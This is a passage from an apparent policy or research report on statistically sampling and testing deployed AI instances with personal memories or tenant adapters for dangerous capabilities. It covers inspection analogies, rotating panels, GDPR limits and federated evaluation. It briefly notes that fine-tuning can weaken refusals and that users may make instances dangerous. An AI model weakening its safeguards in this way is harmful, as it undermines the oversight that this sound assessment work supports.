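OIML also limits substitutions. The inspectors draw spare meters at random in advance, but they may replace no more than 6% of the sample because meters are damaged, have a broken seal or cannot be found. If more need replacing, the application fails, because this suggests that the lot itself has too many such meters. Meters that the inspectors cannot reach don't count towards the 6%, so the limit offers less protection if those meters are worse than the others.

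The guide sets a limiting quality of 8% at a consumer's risk of 10%. A lot of 20,000 meters with 1,600 faulty ones, exactly at that limit, would pass about 7% of the time. OIML calls the choice of limit a purely political decision about consumer protection and warns that a very low limit would mean checking nearly every meter. The same problem arises in the example fleet, where a tolerance of 0.1% requires testing 1,263 of the 2,000 tenants.

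An assessor could borrow most of this procedure, including the expiry date. A provider's permission to offer memory would then lapse unless a new sample passed, so delaying a test would not extend an old approval. The approval period would have to be much shorter than a meter's because memories change faster. The provider would also have to copy each selected state when it is drawn, which corresponds to the ban on repairs.

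### Engines and cars on the road

EU law requires similar checks on vehicles. *Annex II Conformity of in-service engines or vehicles* (2020), which covers truck and bus engines, requires tests of each engine family at least every two years, though the manufacturer can ask to stop five years after production ends. The tester starts with at least three engines, keeps a running count of those that fail, and compares it with pass and fail limits. The sample can grow to ten, according to DieselNet, a technical reference site.

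The legal text sets both risks by requiring that a family with 20% defective engines have a 90% chance of passing, and one with 60% defective engines a 10% chance. In the example fleet, 20% would be 200,000 personal memory states that exceed the limit. Such a small sample can still detect a design fault that most engines in a family share, but would be almost useless for finding a rare dangerous AI instance.

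*In-Service Conformity Report 2024* (Lindell, 2025) notes that the authorities that approve new car models have had to run in-service tests since January 2020. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (European Commission, 2023) also lets qualified third parties run tests and requires manufacturers to give testers the information they need through a shared platform. A test car must meet criteria for being "properly maintained and used", which is fair to manufacturers because they cannot control what owners do to their cars. The same rule would defeat the purpose of testing adapted AI instances, because it could exclude those that users have deliberately made dangerous.

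The Swedish Transport Agency's *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* shows the scale of such a programme. The agency planned to test 81 vehicles, did not identify three of them, and added one, for a total of 79 tests. Of these, 77 passed and two failed, one of them an extreme outlier that the agency was still investigating. The vehicles came from at least a dozen manufacturers, so the overall pass rate is weak evidence about any one model.

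The European Union (2025) is adding a less intrusive source of evidence under its Euro 7 rules. Cars will measure their own emissions and send anonymous data over the air, and authorities will receive a random sample. A provider could similarly report data from many instances without inspecting their memories. But usage logs and memory sizes are only weak proxies for capability, whereas a car's monitor measures the emissions that the law limits.

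### What rejecting a fleet could mean

When a fleet fails, deleting only the exceeding instances found in the sample would leave nearly all such instances in place. If 5 of 2,995 tested personal memory states exceed, the best estimate is that about 1,670 exceed across the fleet, and deleting the five would leave about 1,665.

Switching off memory for everyone, or unloading every tenant's adapter, would be the equivalent of removing a rejected lot of meters. All instances would then return to the base model, which scored below the capability threshold. A provider that stores each user's state separately could do this much faster than a utility can replace meters. However, hundreds of thousands of harmless users would lose a useful feature, and a determined user could paste saved notes back into the conversation. Restoring an older copy of each user's memory would be less disruptive, but it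 would help only if a sample from that date had passed.

EU rules on carbon dioxide suggest a milder response. If in-service checks show that cars do not match their declared emissions, the EU requires a correction for the whole vehicle family, because it treats the sample as representative. It applies a similar correction to heavy vehicles after a failed sequential sample. The provider of a failed fleet could likewise treat every instance as if the base model had reached the threshold, and apply the stricter safeguards that its own policy requires at that level. The provider would not have to find the other exceeding instances first, and users would keep their instances' memories. The safeguards would have to work on adapted instances too, which is uncertain because fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

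For tenants, the provider could apply the safeguards at once, then test every adapter and lift the safeguards for each customer whose adapter passes. The provider and the assessor should agree on these consequences before the sample is drawn. Otherwise the provider would decide how much a failure matters only after learning what responding to it would cost.

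## Repeated surveys with rotating panels or fresh samples

A fleet that passes in January may no longer pass in April, because memories grow and users join and leave. An assessor who repeats the survey can test the same instances each time, draw a fresh sample, or use a rotating panel, which replaces part of the sample in each round. Keeping the same instances measures change most precisely, while fresh samples cover more of the fleet. Statistical agencies often use rotating panels as a compromise.

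### How the US unemployment survey rotates

The Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, covers about 60,000 eligible households a month. Each household takes part for four months, leaves for eight, and returns for a final four. In any month, one-eighth of the sample is in its first interview, one-eighth in its second, and so on. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, this scheme dates from July 1953.

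According to the survey's technical manual, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey* (2019), surveys one month apart share 75% of their households. The overlap falls to 25% after three months and to zero after four to eight, then rises to 50% after twelve, when households have returned to the sample. The eight-month break therefore helps the survey compare a month with the same month a year earlier. If an assessor kept each AI instance for four consecutive quarterly rounds and then dropped it, successive rounds would also overlap by 75%, but rounds a year apart would not overlap.

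### The variance of a change

Suppose each round tests *n* instances and a share *k* of them are in both rounds. Let σ² be the variance of scores between instances, and let ρ here be the correlation between an instance's scores in the two rounds. Each round's average has variance σ²/*n*. The *kn* shared instances each add a covariance of ρσ², so the covariance between the two averages is *kn*ρσ²/*n*², or *k*ρσ²/*n*. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

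2σ²/*n* − 2*k*ρσ²/*n* = 2σ²(1 − *k*ρ)/*n*

With *k* = 0.75 and ρ = 0.8, the variance is 60% lower than with fresh samples. Keeping the whole sample would lower it by 80%.

The same covariance makes an average over both rounds less precise. Its variance is σ²(1 + *k*ρ)/(2*n*), which is 60% higher than with fresh samples for the same *k* and ρ. In *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, Cantwell therefore advises less overlap when averages matter most.

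Cantwell considers a ρ of 0.8 realistic for employment but suggests about 0.5 for unemployment. For AI instances, test noise could make ρ even lower. In the earlier pilot example, noise accounted for 16 of the 25 units of variance in measured scores. Even if no instance's capability changed between rounds, ρ would be only 9/25, or 0.36, and a 75% overlap would lower the variance by just 27%. Raising ρ to 0.8 would take about seven runs per instance in each round.

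Overlap also does little to help detect changes in a rare capability. Suppose the exceeding share rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and every instance that exceeded before still does. With 3,000 tests per round, the standard error of the change is about 0.10 percentage points with fresh samples and 0.07 with 75% overlap. The increase is only 0.1 points, so either design could easily miss it. Panels are therefore more useful for tracking average scores than for tracking the exceeding share.

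Statisticians can also use overlap to improve the current round's estimate. In composite estimation, they update the previous estimate by the change among shared units, then combine it with the new sample's result. Cantwell shows that this can lower the variance of the current estimate by 19% when half the sample is shared and ρ = 0.8. It can also introduce bias. In 2014 and 2015, the Current Population Survey's composite estimates of unemployment were on average more than 100,000 people lower than its simpler estimates. If every round's result is zero, composite estimation cannot improve the estimate.

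### What overlap costs in coverage

Four quarterly rounds of 3,000 tests cover about 12,000 distinct instances if every sample is fresh. With 75% overlap between rounds, each round after the first adds 750 new instances, for a total of 5,250. The table assumes that the same instances exceed the threshold all year.

| Design | Distinct instances tested | Chance of finding any exceeding instance if 0.02% exceed | Chance that a fleet with 0.1% exceeding is clean in all four rounds |
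|---|---|---|---|
| Same instances | 3,000 | 45% | 5% |
| 75% overlap | 5,250 | 65% | 0.5% |
| Fresh samples | 12,000 | 91% | 0.0006% |

If the first sample happens to miss every instance that exceeds the capability threshold, a fixed panel will keep missing them each quarter. Drawing a fresh sample each quarter gives the assessor a new chance to find one.

Pooling four clean fresh rounds gives an upper bound of 3/12,000, or 0.025%, on the average exceeding share over those rounds. If the fleet never changed, this bound also applies to the latest round. In a changing fleet, the share could have been zero in the first three rounds and 0.1% in the last, so without further assumptions the bound for the latest round is still 0.1%.

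Assuming a limit on how fast the exceeding share can grow would allow some pooling. If the share can at most double each quarter, the earlier shares must have been at least a half, a quarter and an eighth of the latest one, and four clean rounds bound the latest share at about 0.053%. But a new memory feature or a widely shared skill file could raise the share much faster. Pooling is weaker still with 75% overlap, because 12,000 clean tests then cover only 5,250 instances and support a bound of only 0.057%, even in an unchanging fleet.

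### When repetition changes the answers

Each of the eight groups in the Current Population Survey is a representative sample, so their unemployment figures should differ only by chance. To check this, the U.S. Census Bureau divides each group's estimate by the average of all eight. These are the averages for 2014 and 2015.

| Interview | Unemployed | Employed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.14 | 1.02 |
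| Second | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Third | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Fourth | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Fifth | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Sixth | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Seventh | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Eighth | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Estimated unemployment was 23% higher at the first interview than at the eighth. This may be partly because the first and fifth interviews are usually in person and the others by telephone. Response rates also differ between interviews. Cantwell describes another cause, panel conditioning, in which people learn that certain answers bring extra questions and start to avoid giving those answers.

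A fixed panel with these biases would have shown unemployment falling by 7% between the first and second months even if actual unemployment had not changed. A rotating panel has the same mix of first and later interviews every month, so a stable bias mostly cancels when statisticians compare months. However, *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2017) found that the bias had worsened over time and jumped after the survey's 1994 redesign, with rising nonresponse a likely contributor.

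Studies of people who use AI over several days have to separate the effects of personalisation from those of repeated exposure. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model in five daily sessions. The model received a summary of each person's earlier conversations in one group, a survey-based profile in another, and no personal information in a control group. Perceptions of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly because of repeated exposure, not personalisation. Without the control group, the researchers could have wrongly attributed these changes to memory. The study measured people's attitudes and behaviour, not the model's capability, but a fleet panel needs a similar control, such as repeated tests of the base model with an empty memory.

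People may also give an instance less material as they get used to it. In a 14-day trial of an emotional-support agent, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) found that users' opening messages became about 3.4% shorter each day, while the number of daily sessions showed no reliable trend. At that rate, the messages would be over a third shorter by the last day. Two weeks may be too short to show how an instance develops. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) spent four weeks following users of a chatbot that retrieved their past conversations. Earlier research had recommended at least four weeks for detecting non-linear patterns.

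### Testing a copy instead of the live instance

An assessor can avoid panel conditioning by testing a copy of an instance's stored state and discarding the copy afterwards. OpenClaw, an agent program, keeps its memory in plain text files and a small database, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), so this should be easy to do. Household surveys can't use this method because people remember earlier interviews.

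A live test can change the instance. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that when an OpenClaw session is about to exceed the amount of text the model can handle at once, the program silently prompts the agent to save lasting notes. A long capability test could trigger this step and leave solutions to the test problems in the agent's memory. The next round could then show a large but misleading gain, since the banking agent described earlier improved almost entirely on tasks it had already attempted. The test might also leave a hazardous procedure in the memory of a real user's agent.

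Live tests have the advantage of including every part of the deployed system. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), participants pasted test questions into their own ChatGPT accounts. But ChatGPT can draw on past chats, so a second round with the same accounts might measure the effect of the first round's questions as well as that of ordinary use.

Two recent studies tested agents at several stages of memory growth without letting the tests change the memory. *ManimAgent* (2026) gave the same problems to frozen copies of one agent's memory with 0, 50, 100 and 200 records, in a separate run from the one that built the memory. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran more than 400 simulations of 50 to 200 sessions each. The agent answered fixed questions at set points, and its accuracy generally fell as sessions accumulated. The questions tested whether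 it could still use facts planted in artificial histories, so the decline is weak evidence about hazardous skills, but it does show that a panel should allow for scores that fall as memories grow.

There is less evidence from real use. *Springdrift* (2026) followed one agent for 23 days with detailed logs and called for comparisons of several instances. None of these studies repeatedly tested the capabilities of a random sample of users' own instances.

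Even with copies, the test or the service may change between rounds. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends detecting drift in an agent by repeating the same task with the model version, configuration, tools and initial memory fixed. An assessor could therefore keep a few frozen copies from the first round and retest them every quarter. If their scores change by more than chance would explain, memory growth cannot be the cause. Test problems can leak into a later model's training data, so the assessor should also replace some of them. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes repeating either the same set or a calibrated rotating version, and attaching the model version, memory policy and an expiry date to each result.

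If the provider keeps dated backups, the assessor can draw a fresh sample each round and still measure change precisely. The assessor tests each sampled state as it is now and as it was a quarter ago, so each comparison uses the same instances at both dates. A random sample of 400 of the 3,000 states would be enough to follow the average. With a standard deviation of 5 points between instances and ρ = 0.8, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.16 points.

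### Deleted, reset and new accounts

Accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, show how quickly a panel could shrink. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found a median of 2.48 minutes between the first and last recorded activity of 15,082 accounts, and only 13.1% were active for at least 72 hours. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 92.7% of agents had become inactive within a 40-day window. These rates poorly predict dropout in a commercial fleet, because inactive accounts may still exist and people probably keep a useful assistant longer than an experimental account. A five-day pilot in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) also had a high early dropout rate, even though its participants had volunteered.

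An assessor should treat different kinds of loss differently. A deleted state has left the fleet and no longer counts towards *P*. A reset state stays in the fleet with an almost empty memory, and an abandoned one stays with its memory intact. Replacing either with an active instance would bias the sample. Instances that the assessor cannot test, such as those whose users refuse, are missing data.

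Tracking only the states that survive between surveys can exaggerate growth. Suppose adaptation has added an average of 5 points to scores in the example fleet. Over a year, users delete 200,000 states with an average gain of 3 points, which leaves 800,000 with an average gain of 5.5. The survivors gain another 2 points, and 200,000 new states start with an average gain of 1. The fleet's average gain is then 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.2 points, an increase of 1.2. The measured increase would be 2 points in a panel of survivors, or 2.5 if the survivors' final average were compared with the whole original panel's starting average.

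A fixed panel also contains no new accounts. Even if none of its instances exceeds the threshold, it gives no information about the 200,000 states created since the draw, a fifth of the fleet. The Current Population Survey avoids a similar gap by regularly adding newly built homes to its sample. An assessor could sample new accounts at the same rate as the original fleet, which would take about 600 tests here.

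Instances can also move between strata. Under the earlier Neyman split, each sampled light state represents about 450 states and each heavy one about 26. A light state that becomes heavy must keep its weight of 450, because its chance of selection has not changed. A few such states could dominate the estimate. The same problem arises in business surveys when firms grow. *On variances of changes estimated from rotating panels and dynamic strata* shows how to calculate the variance when firms change strata and the sample is partly renewed.

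### Bridging a change of base model

A new base model changes every instance at once. In the earlier case, the base model was 10 points below *T* and the average gain was 5 points. If scores are normally distributed with a spread of 1.5 points between instances, about 430 of the million personal memory states exceed *T*. An update that adds one point to every score raises that number to about 3,800, nearly four times the tolerated share. A clean sample from before an update therefore can't justify passing the fleet afterwards.

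The Census Bureau ran a parallel survey in 1992 and 1993 before introducing an automated questionnaire. It also phased in a new sample design from April 2014 to July 2015, because an abrupt switch could have caused a break in the estimates. For an AI fleet, the equivalent is a bridging round, in which the assessor tests the same memory states on the old and new base models at the same time.

With backups, the assessor can split the total change into two parts. The first is the difference between last quarter's memories and today's when both run on the old model. The second is the difference between the old and new models when both use today's memories. This takes three tests per state, and the provider has to keep the old model available until the round ends.

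The bridge keeps average scores comparable over time, but it cannot show that an instance that passed on the old model would pass on the new one. Two models can gain very different amounts from the same memory, as the banking experiment showed, so adding the average shift to every old score would misjudge individual instances. To show again that at most 0.1% of instances exceed the threshold, the assessor needs about 3,000 tests on the new model with no instance exceeding it.

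Some effects of an update appear only later, when the new model starts rewriting memories. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model partway through some simulations and compared each run with a matching run without the replacement. When the replaced model had been maintaining the memory, the agent lost facts it had previously kept. Memory systems based on retrieval were almost unaffected. A bridging round on the day of the update would miss such losses, and any gains from better consolidation. To measure them, an assessor could replay the same past sessions through both versions and test the resulting memories.

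## Data-protection law, consent and refusals

All the sampling plans so far assume that the assessor can open every selected instance. The law may forbid opening instances that hold personal memories, and people may refuse access. In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person.

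### What the GDPR requires for a test

To test one personal memory state, an assessor copies the stored memory, loads the copy into a test version of the model, runs the problems and reads the answers. Each step counts as processing under the GDPR, even if the assessor deletes the copy the next day.

Making the copy requires a legal basis. The most likely bases are the user's consent, a legal obligation, or a "legitimate interest" that the user's interests do not outweigh. The copy also has to satisfy *purpose limitation*. Users let the system remember things to get better answers, and a capability test is a different purpose. Without consent or a statute, the assessor has to show that the two purposes are compatible. The GDPR treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if they have proper safeguards, but a company's own safety test might not count as research.

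*Data minimisation* limits the data an assessor may use, both in loading the memory and in running the test, to what the purpose requires. A biology test arguably doesn't need the user's notes about a divorce. But removing them changes the memory, and possibly which entries the system retrieves. A pilot could run the same problems on full and stripped copies of the memory. If the scores matched, the assessor would have little justification for using full copies.

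Some memories contain *special categories* of data, such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The law forbids processing these unless a separate exception applies, such as explicit consent, and a legitimate interest is not enough. An assessor can't tell which memories mention a diagnosis without searching them, so the safest approach is to treat every memory as sensitive. Many memories also describe friends, patients or colleagues who never used the service.

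The answers can be personal data too, because a model with memory may repeat what it has stored. Automated grading would mean fewer people see them. OpenAI used automated classifiers for its figures on business use and says no employee reviewed individual customers' data. Human review is contentious. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September, alleging that outside companies review conversations without users' consent.

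The organisation responsible must carry out an impact assessment before starting if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. A test of thousands of long personal memories would probably pose such a risk.

### Consumer accounts and tenants

For consumer accounts, the provider usually decides how and why to use the data, which makes it the *controller*. It can decide to run a capability test if it meets the conditions above. For a tenant's instances, the tenant is usually the controller and the provider is a *processor*, which may use the data only on the tenant's instructions. A provider that tested those instances for its own purposes would become a controller for that test, would need its own legal basis, and would probably break its contract. An adapter trained on technical documents might contain no personal data, but trade-secret law and the contract would still protect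 it.

Some business customers also have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep prompts or answers after serving a request. A customer may then store the instance's memory on its own servers and send the relevant passages with each request. The adapted instance still exists, but the provider has no stored state to copy and may not know that the instance belongs in the sampling frame. If the provider hosts a tenant's adapter, however, it has to keep the adapter's weights so that it can load them.

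### The EU's changes in 2026

The GDPR's existing rules still applied in early November 2026, although the EU was negotiating changes. On 21 October, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus package. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their position.

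The most relevant proposal, a new Article 88bis, would presume that companies using or training AI have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. That could give an assessor a legal basis for copying and loading memories without consent. But the Council's text refers to the existing right to object, so some users could still opt out. It also adds safeguards to a separate exception for sensitive data used to develop and operate AI systems.

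Another proposal concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says the same data may be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for an independent recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. Lewis Silkin says the Council would keep the definition of personal data and clarify how it applies, while critics cited by The Paypers say the change would narrow it. An outside assessor who received coded copies could benefit, but a long memory that mentions an employer, a town and an illness may identify its user without a name.

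The part of the package that amends the EU's AI Act is already law; Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates its adoption to 29 June. Under the changes that Parliament and Council agreed, companies may process personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's proposal would require a company to show that other data would not suffice, keep the sensitive data secure and delete them afterwards. These conditions could serve as a model for measuring dangerous capabilities, although that is a different purpose.

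### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In a New York copyright case, the parties disputed how many users' conversations to sample. The case falls under American rules on evidence, not the GDPR. The New York Times and other news organisations wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI stores old conversations in compressed form and said it could not search billions of them, so the parties negotiated a sample. The plaintiffs first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

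The sample is large because relevant conversations are rare. The plaintiffs and their expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their works, or 200 to 1,200 in the sample.

The parties disputed whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the conversations that a search identified as relevant. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that de-identification removes names and contact details but leaves private information, such as a user's finances or immigration status. The users were not parties to the case and had no chance to object. OpenAI noted that in 2006 two New York Times reporters identified a woman from search queries that AOL had released without names. It proposed using search terms and text matching to find relevant conversations, and automated classifiers to describe the rest.

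Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She held that conversations containing no copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence. On privacy, she relied on the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, de-identification, and a protective order restricting use of the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

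There is also a statistical argument for producing the whole sample. If OpenAI had searched the sample and produced only the results, the plaintiffs could not have measured how much relevant material the search missed.

After the plaintiffs won the order, OpenAI first produced a version with about 19 billion redactions, or roughly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo it, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI also replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. These replacements would make up at least 8.7% of the sample, above the 6% at which an application is rejected under the meter inspectors'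 guide. The plaintiffs say the replacements made conversations that drew on live web content too rare in the sample.

OpenAI denies violating the order to preserve data or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The court appears not to have ruled on the sanctions by early November. Meanwhile, Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*).

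An assessor of the example fleet would open about 3,000 personal memory states, far fewer than 20 million conversations, though one state may summarise years of a person's life. De-identification would also be harder, because heavy redaction could remove the procedures that raise an instance's capability, whereas copied articles can still be counted after names are removed.

### What refusals do to the upper bound

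Suppose the assessor can reach a fraction *c* of the fleet and has an upper bound *b* on the exceeding share there. Without any assumption about the others, all of them could exceed the threshold, so the bound for the whole fleet is

*c* × *b* + (1 − *c*)

If 30% of users refuse and the assessor has bounded the share exceeding the threshold among the rest at 0.1%, the fleet's bound is 0.7 × 0.1% + 30%, or 30.07%. Inviting more people barely lowers this bound, which would still be 30% even if the assessor tested all 700,000 willing users and found none exceeding the threshold.

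If the assessor makes no assumptions about the personal memory states it cannot test, a pass at 0.1% allows at most 1,000 of the million to be out of reach. If all 1,000 are, none of the others can exceed the threshold. With 500 out of reach, a pass would take about 6,000 tests, none of them finding a state above the threshold. Among the 2,000 tenants, three refusals rule out a pass. With two, the assessor would have to show that no other tenant exceeds the threshold, which takes 1,899 tests.

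It is very unlikely that every refuser has an exceeding instance, so the assessor could instead assume a limit on how much more often refusers have one than participants do. The table assumes that 30% refuse.

| Exceeding share among refusers, relative to participants | Fleet bound after 2,995 clean tests | Clean tests needed for a fleet bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 2 times | 0.13% | 3,890 |
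| 5 times | 0.22% | 6,590 |
| 10 times | 0.37% | 11,080 |
| 50 times | 1.6% | 47,000 |
| No limit | 30.07% | impossible |

The tests do not show which row is right, so an assessor should publish several rows and explain why they rely on one of them.

### Weighting and who refuses

Surveys usually handle refusals by weighting. The assessor groups instances by characteristics the provider knows for all of them, such as adaptation volume or industry, then weights the participants in each group to represent those who refused. If 40% of heavy users agree, the assessor multiplies the ordinary sampling weight of each heavy user's tested instance by 2.5.

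Suppose 75% of light users, 60% of medium users and 40% of heavy users agree to take part. Under the exceeding shares assumed for the Neyman split, exceeding instances make up 0.048% of the fleet but only 0.033% of the participants' instances, because heavy users are underrepresented. Weighting each group by its share of the fleet brings the estimate back to 0.048%.

The correction works only if participants and refusers within a group have the same share of exceeding instances. If only 10% of heavy users with exceeding instances agree to testing, while 40% of all heavy users still agree, the weighted estimate falls to about 0.026%, roughly half the true figure. The participants' results would not reveal the error. If testing finds no exceeding instances, the weighted estimate is still zero, and the bound for the fleet depends entirely on the assumption of equal shares.

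There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. A drug company with an adapter trained on unpublished research has more to lose from a test than a chain of cafés does. The memory of a security researcher's instance may contain flaws that clients have not yet fixed, and somebody building a weapon would almost certainly refuse. In the copyright case, The Times demanded other people's conversations while invoking reporters' privilege to protect its own staff's conversations with OpenAI's models. Its refusal was legitimate, but specialised users with sensitive material are also the most likely to have instances with unusual skills.

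Many others will ignore the request. The assessor could approach a random subset of non-participants again, offering better safeguards or payment. If half then agreed, about 15% of the fleet would remain out of reach. Comparing these late participants' results with those of the first participants would give some evidence of how non-participants differ from participants, but none about those who still did not agree.

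### Consent, audit clauses or a statutory duty

Asking for consent respects users most, and explicit consent also permits the use of sensitive data. But some users will refuse, as described above, others may withdraw consent later, and a user cannot consent for a patient whose details are in the instance's memory. A provider could switch off memory for anyone who refuses, which returns that instance to the base model. If 30% refused and had their memory switched off, the bound for the original million would be 0.07%. However, the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a regulator might decide that it isn't if users lose a feature by refusing.

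A contractual audit clause suits tenants better. Through it, the tenant could instruct the provider to let an independent assessor test its adapter, and the provider could add the clause as contracts come up for renewal. A provider may also decline to host an adapter that nobody may test, which is easier to justify when the customer is a company than when it is a private person. However, large customers with sensitive data would use their bargaining power to press for exemptions, and rival providers could attract them by not requiring the clause. Because the assessment allows only two untested tenants, a few exemptions would prevent a pass. For consumers, a clause buried in the terms of service would not amount to valid consent.

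A statutory duty could bring *c* closest to 1. It would supply a legal basis and, if the legislature wrote in suitable safeguards, an exception for sensitive data. It would also bind all providers equally, so none could win customers by refusing tests. But it would face the objection OpenAI raised in New York, that it would expose the private lives of uninvolved people without asking them. An EU law would also have to be proportionate, and The Paypers notes that the Court of Justice has struck down EU law in data-retention cases. A narrow duty would have the best chance, for instance one limited to a few thousand randomly drawn states, automated grading and prompt deletion.

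Even legal compulsion would leave gaps in the records. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI had destroyed nearly all its logs from developers' applications and said that it did not control its enterprise customers' ChatGPT logs. A statute would therefore have to require the provider to copy each selected state when the sample is drawn. It would also have to cover memories that customers keep on their own servers, which an assessor could reach only by running the test there.

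## Testing on the device or inside the tenant's systems

An assessor who may not take a copy of an instance's memory can use *federated evaluation*, which runs the test on each selected device or customer system and returns only a score, or a total over many scores. This still counts as processing under the GDPR, and people can still refuse, but those who agree would reveal one number instead of years of notes.

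### How Apple tests personalised software

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Apple built to evaluate software that adapts to its user. One example is speech recognition, which each device adjusts to its owner's contacts, searches and frequently visited places.

Apple publishes a list of tasks. A device downloads the list only if the device is genuine, its owner has opted in to data collection, and it is idle, plugged in and on an unmetered network. The device checks further conditions, such as its software version, and picks a matching task at random, using a sampling rate Apple has set. It then downloads the full task, including any models, and runs it on records stored locally. The device returns the scores over an encrypted connection, and Apple's server removes identifiers such as IP addresses.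 The task closes after a set time or once enough results have arrived.

The sampling rate gives each eligible device a known chance of selection, but many devices are not eligible. Paulik and colleagues acknowledge that the opt-in and charging requirements can bias the results. Closing a task once enough results have arrived also favours devices that respond quickly.

Grading on the device was also difficult because no human transcripts existed there, so Apple estimated the error rate from a model's confidence in each recognised word. The estimate was 14.4% with 10,000 requests and settled near 13% with 100,000 or more. On a central test set with human transcripts, the estimated rate was 12.1% and the actual rate was 12.0%. The on-device estimate was about one point higher because Apple had removed recordings of pure background noise from the central set. A capability test comes with an answer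 key, so multiple-choice problems are easy to grade on a phone, but grading a long laboratory plan may require a model too large to run there.

Apple found results from single devices too uncertain to use and relied on totals across many. That works for tuning a speech recogniser, but to estimate *P*, each device would have to run enough problems to determine whether its own score reached *T*, then return 1 if it did and 0 if not. Adding up the ones and dividing by the number of instances gives *P*. *FLAM* (2026) shows more generally that averaging participants' scores can give a different answer from pooling their data. If one device solves 9 of 10 problems and another solves 10 of 100, the average success rate is 50% but the pooled rate is 17%.

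*Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues at Google, 2019) used the approach to find which users benefit when a device fine-tunes a shared model on local data. This is close to measuring Δᵢ on each device, though not for hazardous skills.

### Adding up answers without seeing them

A result of 1 could put the owner under suspicion, so an assessor may want to promise never to see individual results. *Secure aggregation* reveals only their sum. Suppose devices A, B and C hold the results 0, 1 and 0. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which the first device adds to its result and the second subtracts. If the numbers are 17 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 8 for B and C, the devices send 22, −8 and −13. None of these reveals a device's result, but they add up to 1, the sum of the original results. If a device drops out, the others can reconstruct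 its missing numbers from shares they received beforehand, as *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) explains.

An exact sum can still reveal one person's result, because a dishonest server could group a real device with fake ones whose results it knows, then subtract those results from the total. *Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise. It requires that including or leaving out any one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1 this limit is about 2.7, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

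The noise can enter in two places. In *randomized response*, each device adds its own. It reports its true result with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and the opposite result the other 27% of the time. If *a* is the share of ones received, the estimated exceeding share and its standard error are

*P* = (*a* − 0.269) / 0.462

SE = √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*) / 0.462

This is the same correction as for a test that makes mistakes, except that the assessor knows the error rates exactly. With *P* near 0.1%, *a* is about 0.269, and a standard error of 0.05 percentage points requires about 3.7 million responses, but the example fleet has only a million personal memory states.

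The alternative is to compute the exact sum where no one can see it, then add noise once. Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.4 instances. With 3.7 million responses and a true share of 0.1%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 61 instances, so the noise adds almost nothing to the total error. The table compares the methods at that share.

| Method, at ε = 1 | Standard error with 3,000 responses | Standard error if all million states respond | Responses for a standard error of 0.05 points |
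|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count, no privacy noise | 0.058 points | 0 | 4,000 |
| Noise added once to the sum | 0.075 points | 0.00014 points | 5,500 |
| Randomized response | 1.75 points | 0.096 points | 3.7 million |

This difference matters most when the trait is rare. If 30% of the fleet exceeded the threshold, randomized response from every state would estimate that share with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. If only 0.1% exceeded it, the standard error would be about the same size, and therefore as large as the share itself. The million states would send about 269,000 ones. The 1,000 states over the threshold would raise that total by only about 460, while chance alone moves it by about 440.

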